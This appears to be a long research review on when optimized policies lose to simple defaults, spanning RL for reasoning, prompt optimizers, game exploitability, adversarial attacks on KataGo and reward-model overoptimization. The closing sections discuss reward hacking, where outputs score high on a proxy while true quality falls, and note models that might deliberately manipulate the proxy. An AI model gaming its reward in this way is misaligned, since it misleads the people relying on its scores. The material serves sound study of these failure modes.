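Suppose an untuned model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% but reduces the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, training raises the average success rate from 11% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success is 96% for the untuned model and 50% for the trained model.

Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the untuned models overtook them as the number of attempts grew to tens or hundreds. On a test called Minerva, an untuned model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

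Lucky guesses might explain why the untuned models caught up, because a model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems in one benchmark. Each model had answered 25 of them correctly. The untuned model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. The untuned models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess is much less likely to pass all the tests.

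The trained model is still the better choice for a user who wants one answer. The untuned model's advantage is useful only if something, such as a set of software tests, can pick out the correct answer among many attempts. A majority vote would not help with a problem that the model solves in 2% of its attempts. Yue and colleagues use pass@k to study the range of problems a model can solve, not to recommend a way of using the model.

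### Can longer or better training extend the range?

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training may fail to add new abilities. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward r with the group's average:

advantage = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r),

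with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem with a 0.5% success rate and groups of eight attempts, this happens 96% of the time.

Longer training gives the model more chances to succeed. In the same example, 100 groups would include at least one success about 98% of the time, as long as the success rate did not fall. Cai and colleagues cite research in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve, as well as studies that reached more favourable conclusions with measures that take the reasoning into account.

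Their own solution is to help the model with problems at the edge of its range. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem, wrote solutions to 20 problems near that edge with the help of a teacher model, trained the model on those solutions, and then continued with reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Across five models, average pass@256 was 9.8 percentage points higher than for the untuned models, and success with a single attempt also rose. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, so it hardly changed the range in these tests.

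The teacher supplied some of the new solutions in Cai and colleagues' work, so their gain does not show that reinforcement learning alone can extend the range. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can extend it. Their models were fairly small and date from 2025 or earlier, so their results do not establish a limit on what longer training can do for current models.

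### Evolving programs or sampling them

The question of what the elaborate parts add also applies to search programs built around language models. In "code evolution", a language model repeatedly rewrites programs, and the system tests the results and builds on the promising ones. Gideoni and colleagues, whose searches for scaffolds lost to a majority vote, also worked in other fields, where they compared code evolution with two simple methods. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for programs in batches and shows the model a random selection of earlier ones that ran successfully.

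In one comparison, independent sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve, an open-source code-evolution system, each had $20 per problem to improve the best known bounds on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so narrow wins could be luck.

How people stated a problem could matter more than the search method. For one problem, search had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the search was easier and covered a wider class of functions. With the restated problem, all three methods reached 0.3482.

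AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, kept a clear lead on one of the nine problems, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions. It found an arrangement of 593, while the two simple methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so its lead may not be due to its search method. Gideoni and colleagues also mention a later study in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

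Independent sampling did worse in machine-learning competitions with a 24-hour limit. It matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in only two of ten, while sequential sampling did so in six. Seeing earlier attempts apparently helps with this kind of work. On ten problems that required a program to find good approximate solutions, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight and had a higher average score.

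### Auditing prompt optimizers

Other systems search for the best prompt, the instructions a language model receives with each question. In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) replaced the elaborate parts of such systems with a simple procedure. It shows a language model a few random examples of the task, asks for a prompt, scores the prompt on a validation set, and keeps the best one so far.

StablePrompt normally uses PPO to train the model that writes the prompts. Without this training, accuracy was almost unchanged on two sets of text-classification tasks, and a run cost about a third as much, mainly because it could use a cheaper graphics processor. PPO led by 2.3 points on open-ended generation, 1.8 points on a broad test of knowledge, and 4.4 points on working out instructions from examples. The version without training closed that last gap when it ran for about three times as many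 rounds.

GEPA, another optimizer, has a language model read records of failed attempts and then rewrite the prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, GEPA and the simple procedure both averaged 61.1% over six tests, compared with 50.2% for the original prompts. The simple procedure cost $7.70 per test and GEPA cost $11.34. GEPA led by 6 points on questions that require combining several documents and by almost 5 on one set of mathematics problems, while the simple procedure led on three other tests.

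The tie partly depends on a choice Chen made after a weak result. The simple procedure first scored 45.7% on a fact-checking test, and Chen instead reported a much longer run that scored 54.7%. With the first score, the procedure's average would have been about 59.6%. A longer run would also have helped the procedure on the document questions, but there Chen kept the shorter run in the main comparison.

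The scores used to choose the prompts greatly overestimated how well the prompts performed. The table shows the simple procedure's results on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. All figures are percentages.

| Test and model | Chosen prompt, validation | Chosen prompt, test | Original prompt, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench, GPT-4.1-mini | 96.7 | 51.5 | 48.1 |
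| IFBench, Qwen3-8B | 88.3 | 43.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME, GPT-4.1-mini | 80.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 55.3 | 47.3 |

The chosen prompts still beat the originals in every row, so the forecasts failed but the optimization did not lose to a default. Chen attributes the gaps to the winner's curse, which fits the AIME results well. The procedure scored about 20 prompts on 15 questions. If the prompts were equally good and their scores independent, luck would raise the best score by about 24 points, which is most of the larger AIME gap of 32 points. On IFBench, with 30 questions, luck would explain only about 17 points of the 45-point gap, so the validation questions there were probably easier than the test questions, or of a different kind.

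More elaborate optimizers sometimes lost to the original prompt. A version of GEPA that merges successful prompts scored 29.1% on IFBench with Qwen3-8B, compared with 38.6% for the original. MIPROv2, which uses a statistical model to guide its search, scored about 3 points below the original prompt on a privacy test with the same model.

### Tuning software with few measurements

Software often has dozens of settings, and measuring the effect of one combination can require rebuilding and testing the whole system. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Ganguly and Menzies (2025) tested how well different methods choose which combinations to measure. They used 127 data sets, mostly from software engineering, whose results were already known but hidden from the methods.

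Random choice measures combinations at random and keeps the best. LITE divides the measured combinations into a small good group and the rest, then measures the unmeasured combination most like the good group. SMAC and DEHB are established optimizers with more complex search procedures. The table shows the percentage of data sets on which each method was best or statistically tied for best among the seven methods tested.

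| Combinations measured | Random choice | LITE | SMAC | DEHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 35 | 32 | 28 | 24 |
| 12 | 43 | 54 | 38 | 25 |
| 24 | 57 | 75 | 63 | 39 |
| 50 | 75 | 82 | 79 | 59 |
| 100 | 85 | 88 | 86 | 64 |
| 200 | 91 | 94 | 90 | 69 |

SMAC was slightly better than random choice at budgets of 18 to 100 measurements but never beat LITE. With 100 measurements, random choice closed an average of 83% of the gap between the average combination and the best known one, compared with 87% for LITE and 85% for SMAC.

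Random choice does well partly because of simple probability. The number of random draws needed to have a chance C of hitting the top fraction ε of options is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − ε).

About 59 random samples give a 95% chance of finding at least one option in the top 5%, however many options there are. Whether that is good enough depends on the task, because the best option may be far better than the rest of the top 5%.

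The comparison may also put the complex methods at a disadvantage. SMAC and DEHB normally generate new combinations, but a fixed data set contains only an existing list, which is what random choice and LITE normally pick from. DEHB also saves effort by giving weak candidates only a short trial, which a table of finished results may not allow.

Ganguly and Menzies suggest a way to decide when to use the heavier methods. They divide the space of possible settings into small regions and count how many contain a meaningful amount of data. With fewer than 5 such regions per 100 rows, they expect simple methods to succeed with up to 50 measurements. At 20 or more regions per 100 rows, they recommend a complex optimizer or a larger budget. They also advise against the simple methods for safety-critical work and for any task where getting 90–95% of the way to the best possible result isn't enough.

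## What happens when others adapt to an optimized policy?

An optimized policy usually loses part of its advantage when others adapt to it, and it can end up far below a default if they exploit its mistakes. Traders and game opponents react to a policy, unlike the mazes and software settings in machine-learning tests. Traders who learn of a profitable signal copy it, which reduces the profit left in it. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an opponent can do more damage by searching for the reply that beats the policy by the widest margin. In games that reward cooperation, adaptation by others can improve the policy's results.

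### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has played rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so it earns 0.25 a round, more than any other policy. If the opponent notices and switches to scissors, the paper policy loses 1 a round.

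Playing all three moves equally often earns 0 on average against anyone. This default is a guarantee, and its price is the 0.25 a round that the player could have earned from the opponent's habit. If p is the chance that the opponent has found the best reply, always playing paper earns

0.25 · (1 − p) − p,

which is positive only if p is below 20%.

A policy's exploitability is the amount by which the best reply beats it, beyond what perfect play by both sides would give. Some policies fall between the two extremes:

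| Policy | Earnings if the habit lasts | Earnings against the best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |
| Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| All three equally | 0 | 0 |

The middle policy keeps two-thirds of the gain with one-third of the risk. It is the best of the three if the chance that the opponent adapts is between 11% and 33%.

In larger games, nobody can calculate the best reply to a policy, so researchers train an opponent against the fixed policy and measure how much it wins. Another test, which needs less computation, is to play the policy against existing programs and record its worst result. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that this test found only about 75% of the exploitability that trained opponents found. Head-to-head results can mislead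 even more. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), a study of a digital card game, agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them, although each figure comes from a single training run.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent designed to exploit weak opponents without becoming exploitable itself. The agent learns from earlier hands. In two small poker games, it won heavily against flawed strategies and held its own against equilibrium play, the poker equivalent of the uniform mix in rock-paper-scissors. But the result against equilibrium play is weak evidence that the agent is hard to exploit. Always playing paper also breaks even against the uniform mix, because the mix doesn't adapt to exploit a predictable opponent.

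### What happens to trading signals after publication

The competition that makes it hard for fund managers to beat an index also erodes individual trading signals. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 signals from 80 published studies, such as a stock's recent returns or the ratio of a company's book value to its market price. For most signals, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks that the signal ranked highest and selling short the fifth it ranked lowest. These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the original studies' samples.

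Between the end of a study's sample and its publication, a gap of 56 months on average, returns were 26% lower than in the sample. After publication, they were 58% lower than in the sample. Overfitting should lower returns on new data whether or not anyone has read the study, so it can explain at most the 26% drop. It may explain less, because some traders probably saw drafts and may have acted on them before publication. The further drop of 32 percentage points suggests that traders acted on the published research.

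Other changes suggest that traders adapted. Trading in the affected stocks increased after publication, and short sellers concentrated more on the stocks the signals ranked lowest. Returns after publication were also lower for signals traders could exploit cheaply. In the first 12 months after the samples ended, returns were almost the same as before, which does not fit a simple account of overfitting, although McLean and Pontiff caution that estimates for such short periods are imprecise.

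The average signal still earned 0.26% a month after publication, before trading costs. Traders tend to stop copying a signal once the remaining profit no longer covers the cost of trading. Some research stays profitable in Grossman and Stiglitz's model for the same reason. The opponent in rock-paper-scissors has no such reason to stop exploiting a policy, because the policy's losses are the opponent's winnings.

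### Did traders learn from the journals?

Later studies dispute how much of the decline publication caused. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared about 200 published signals with signals that a computer had picked from 29,000 accounting ratios only because they had worked in the same periods. After those periods, the published signals kept 53% of their original return and the computer-picked signals kept 51%. So a signal could decay as much as a published one without being published itself.

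Chen and colleagues also looked for the strongest groups of ratios in data from 1963 to 1980. On average, the returns on these groups did not fall from 1981 to 2004, but afterwards they were only about 40% of their original level. Overfitting would have lowered returns from 1981 onward, so the market itself probably changed in the 2000s. Cheaper information and computing may have helped traders find such patterns without reading the journals. When Chen and colleagues allowed for a general fall in returns after 2004, most published signals showed no additional fall after their original samples ended. McLean and Pontiff, whose data end in 2013, found a 53% decline after publication even after removing every general trend, so the two studies disagree about the role of publication.

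Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, give more weight to overfitting. Publication year alone explained 30% of the variation in how much signals' Sharpe ratios fell. Newer signals' ratios fell more, which fits both overfitting and adaptation. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or a record that depended on a few extreme results, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a signal added little.

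Evidence from other countries makes it unlikely that most of the signals were accidents. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies Across the Globe*, tested 241 signals in 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. They suggest that barriers to trading protected the signals elsewhere. Overfitting to American data could also explain a decline only in America, but then trading on the signals abroad would never have earned anything. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) cites research that tested 153 signals in 93 countries and found that most of the signals held up out of sample. The evidence that traders erode real signals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they learn about them from journals.

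### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture enemy stones by enclosing them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, learned mainly by playing against itself. Idealized versions of this method, called self-play, converge on a policy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers to beat KataGo. Each attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo many times, learned only from its own side of the games, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. The researchers blocked this by restricting when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

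A second attacker, trained against the patched program with 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,000 games when the original KataGo chose moves without searching ahead. It still won 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

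The same attacker loses to amateurs because its moves are poor Go and work only if the opponent fails to see that the ring is in danger. Amateurs see the danger, but KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often one move before. So the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. KataGo is still the better choice against anyone who does not know the attack, but people can learn it. A Go expert on the team used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

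### The defences tried since

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using positions with such rings to start some of the program's training games, 0.08% at first. The original attacker almost stopped winning. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that searched 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tried two more defences. First, they alternately trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. Second, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's network design had caused the weakness. The table shows how newly trained attackers did.

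| Defended program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separate attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, separate attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
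| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from repairing the damage. The other successful attacks are variations on the ring. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer confirms this for the separate attacker and for the one that beat the vision transformer. The variations look much alike to a human, but a program that had learned to handle one still lost to another.

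The defences did help. The separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation, mostly failed once the program searched more deeply. Defending against a fixed attack also takes little computation. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that faster ways of finding attacks could eventually make full protection possible.

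Wang and colleagues suggest training a policy against a varied population of opponents instead of only against itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, called league training and PSRO, in a two-player game. These methods generally produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but every policy eventually lost more than half the time to a newly trained opponent.

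None of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested withstood every new attacker. But the win rates may not apply to current networks, because the newest network they tested dates from May 2024 and KataGo was still being trained when a new version came out in May 2026.

### Do simple strategies win repeated games?

The belief that they do comes largely from two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized around 1980. Programs played many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another. In each round, each player chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The program with the highest average score wins.

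Tit for tat won both tournaments, finishing ahead of 13 other entries in the first and 62 in the second. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It can never score more than its opponent within a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It won the tournaments by earning a good score in most of its matches.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original programs and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which tries to escape cycles of retaliation, won 31%, so Axelrod's single run could easily have had a different winner.

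Trained strategies later did better than tit for tat. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) trained strategies with algorithms that repeatedly vary a strategy and keep the changes that raise its score. In a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, the top 11 were all trained this way, and tit for tat never won. But the trained strategies had practised against many of the same opponents, which resembles testing an agent on its training levels.

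Knight and colleagues ran a partial check using a field of 272 strategies that included Axelrod's 63 original entries. Trained strategies took 11 of the top 16 places, and the best original entry, Borufsen's, came 16th. But most of the opponents came from the collection used in training, so the result does not show how the trained strategies would do against entirely new opponents.

### How the field of opponents decides the winner

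A small example shows why no strategy is best in every field. Tit for tat and a strategy that always defects each play 200 rounds against the same ten opponents:

| Opponents | Tit for tat's total | Always defect's total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tit for tat, 2 always cooperate, 2 always defect | 5,198 | 3,624 |
| 2 tit for tat, 6 always cooperate, 2 always defect | 5,198 | 6,808 |

Tit for tat scores the same in both fields. Defection wins the second because it has more opponents who never retaliate.

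Always defecting also offers a guarantee, since it earns at least 1 point a round and never scores less than its opponent. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, it won about 162 of its 175 matches but did not reach the top 15 by score, because it missed the gains from cooperation. The best trained strategies never defected first, cooperated with other strong strategies, and exploited weaker ones that tried to defect.

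The field in Axelrod's second tournament was especially favourable to tit for tat. The entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. Adaptation helped the known policy because the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round. An opponent scores 3 points a round by cooperating, compared with 2.5 for alternating between defection and cooperation and about 1 for constant defection. Knight and colleagues found that when they added one to four extra strategies, tit for tat still came first in 61% to 85% of the possible fields.

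Small changes to the rules can matter more. If each move has a 1% chance of flipping by accident, two tit-for-tat players can fall into a cycle of retaliation. In Knight and colleagues' rerun with this much noise, Borufsen's variant fell to tenth, and tit for tat dropped below it.

How well trained strategies do also depends on the rules. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) reports on 45,686 tournaments, each between strategies drawn at random from a pool of 195. In ordinary tournaments, Harper and colleagues' best trained strategies typically finished in the top 1% or 2%, while tit for tat finished about a third of the way down. But none of those trained strategies was among the 15 best in tournaments with noise. When each round had at least a 10% chance of being the last, strategies that mostly defect did best, because future cooperation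 was worth less.

Entrants can also adapt to the tournament itself. For a 2004 anniversary tournament, a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognize one another. Most of them lowered their own scores to raise those of a few others in the group, and the team's programs took the top three places.

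## When does optimizing an AI system against an imperfect score make it worse?

Optimizing an AI system against an imperfect score makes it worse if the highest-scoring outputs are worse than the ones it already produced. Smaller flaws in the score only reduce the gain. As in the attacks on KataGo, the optimizer searches a fixed network for mistakes, but here the search is a side effect of ordinary training.

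### Reward models and best-of-n

Developers cannot ask people to judge every answer that a language model produces in training, so they train a reward model to predict those judgments. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score r, such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is about

1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Developers then optimize against the score with reinforcement learning or with best-of-n, which leaves the model alone, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If u is an answer's rank by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, the winner of n draws has the density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives the distance from the base distribution:

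KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

### An experiment with an artificial judge

Measuring overoptimization takes more human judgments than researchers can easily pay for. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

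The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the base model's gold score is 0, two formulas fit the results well:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant b measures how quickly the gains erode, and it was smaller for larger proxy models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 answers, and the formula then predicted the results with up to 60,000.

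Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2. Best-of-n then gives:

| Answers drawn | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5 | 0 |

True reward peaks at about 1,400 answers per question. A developer who draws 60,000 has overoptimized but still keeps 93% of the largest possible gain, and would have to draw more than about 200 billion to do worse than the default.

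Reinforcement learning has no such protection. Its curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero 2.7 times as far out, at exp(a/b). Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If the formula holds that far, a training run 2.7 times as long as the best one produces a model no better than the base model, and a longer run produces a worse one. In the best-of-n example, the same decline takes 140 million times as many answers.

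KL is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the base model for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked similar. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

The smooth curves are averages over many questions. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy model scored highest out of 10 was a sponge. The highest-scoring of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. The highest-scoring of 30,000 described a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

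An artificial judge makes the experiment affordable but less realistic. The gold and proxy models had the same basic design, so they may have shared errors that a human judge would not make. The experiment also leaves out any gap between the judgments people give and what they want. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

The pattern also appears in some newer methods that train the language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality.

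### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less decline, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among the answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

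The K term applies because a policy close to the base cannot concentrate on the few best answers. The M term applies because comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody compared. Letting K grow much beyond ln(pM) therefore adds no gain. If p is 1, the second limit is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question. As they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score closely followed the square root of ln M. For the smallest proxy model, a formula using ln M fitted almost as well.

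The theory explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. Its proof uses a proxy equal to the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average. The same is true of estimates adjusted with Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse. The true reward can fall on average only if the reward model's scores differ from what the comparisons justify.

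### Can true reward turn more than once?

Gao and colleagues found their formulas by trial and error. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, as optimization increases, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. The theorem requires true reward to be bounded and stronger optimization to favour higher-scoring outputs consistently. Formally, the ratio of an output's probability under stronger optimization to its probability under weaker optimization must rise with the output's score, and so must the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with optimization strength. Best-of-n meets these requirements.

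The requirements are not quite sufficient. Suppose an answer is good if its score ranks between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-n then returns a good answer with probability

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This rises from 40% with one draw to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 45, then rises to 63% with 1,000. The curve has two turning points even though the example meets every condition.

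In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a version that avoids the problem. They plot average true reward against score rank and show that the best-of-n curve cannot have more turns than this plot. So if the plot turns at most once, the best-of-n curve does too. As n grows, the average true reward from best-of-n approaches the average at the very top of the ranking. If the top-ranked answers are worse than the average answer, best-of-n with enough draws therefore does worse than a single draw.

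### Detecting the turning point

When best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers, nearly half of its picks come from the top 1% by score. A reward model that is accurate overall can therefore still do badly in best-of-n if it misjudges those answers. Gui and colleagues propose comparing the top-scoring answers with the average answer on questions where the truth is known.

They applied this test to 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per question. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the four highest-scored answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six were on the same programming task. With three of those reward models, best-of-n did worse than a single draw as soon as n exceeded 1, and using 32 draws lowered the share of correct programs by 8 to 17 percentage points. With a fourth, the share peaked at two draws and fell 6 points by 32. Best-of-n can therefore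 lose to its default with very few draws, although it rarely did in this sample.

Gui and colleagues also ran the test on half of the questions to predict where a limit on n would help on the other half. The predictions had an AUC of .98, but the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones was almost as good a predictor, with an AUC of .97. Unlike overall accuracy, the top answers also indicate which values of n are risky. A sample of 32 answers cannot reveal a flaw that affects only the top one in 1,000, so the test does not justify using a larger n than the sample covers.

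### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The highest-scoring outputs may disappoint partly because the score sometimes contains enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso write the score as true value plus error and study training with a KL penalty. Weakening the penalty raises the average true value without limit if the error is independent of true value, both are light-tailed (extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast), and true value has no upper limit.

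The penalty can fail when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the base model, some policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base model. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t², so that one output in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that produces such outputs once in 100,000 times raises the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.00015. With a light tail, where the chance is exp(−t), producing them that often would require a KL divergence of about 10. In the heavy-tailed case, the policy almost always behaves like the base model, so its true value is about the same unless true value is also heavy-tailed.

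The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the KL divergence would grow too, in which case true value might still rise. Like Majka and El-Mhamdi, they also study an optimizer that keeps only outputs scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average true value falls back to the default's level as the threshold rises. Gui and colleagues reach the same conclusion for best-of-n when true reward is bounded. They find that true reward plateaus above the default if the error has an exponential tail, and keeps improving if the error is normally distributed.

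With independent errors, the default catches up with optimization but does not beat it. The default can win, even with normally distributed errors, when bad outputs have larger errors than good ones. Suppose half of all outputs are worth 1 and half are worth −1, and the score adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the good outputs and 3 to the bad ones. The score ranks a random good output above a random bad one 74% of the time. Two-thirds of the outputs that score above 1 are good, but more than 99% of those that score above 5 are bad. More generally, when noise is uneven, selecting for very high scores favours options that are measured less accurately.

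Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found no clear sign of heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B, gave ordinary model-written text scores that looked roughly normally distributed. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But in Gui and colleagues' programming test, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model was one of three that made best-of-n worse than a single draw. Light tails therefore offer little reassurance unless the errors are also unrelated to quality, and Kwa and colleagues think they probably are related.

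### When the score leaves out a goal

A score can be accurate about everything it measures and still leave out something important. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and a score that rewards only some of the things people value. The optimizer will give up any amount of an omitted good for a small increase in a rewarded one. They prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted good ends at its lowest possible level.

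Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best choice is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If no amount can fall below zero, a system rewarded only for revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 of each and no diversity or community well-being, for a total of 14.1.

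Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem states that optimizing any incomplete proxy pushes total value below any chosen level, provided that an omitted good can fall low enough, if and only if a compactness condition holds. The condition is that, for every level of total value, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that gains in other goods cannot keep making up for ever larger losses of one good.

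In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. Suppose two goods, x and y, cannot fall below zero and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Total value is x + y, but the proxy rewards only x, so the optimizer ends with about 4.25 of x and none of y. If it starts with 3 of each, total value falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if it starts with 2 of each, total value rises from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness is too weak because it holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether optimization loses to doing nothing. It is too strong because it excludes every measure of value with a lower limit, and proxies can fail under those measures too.

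Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some good the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. If the condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they are now. The condition nearly assumes the conclusion, but it has a practical use, since designers can ask whether they would accept having none of what their score leaves out. The result describes only where optimization ends up, not how soon the harm begins, and an optimizer that has to stay near its starting point may never reach that end point.

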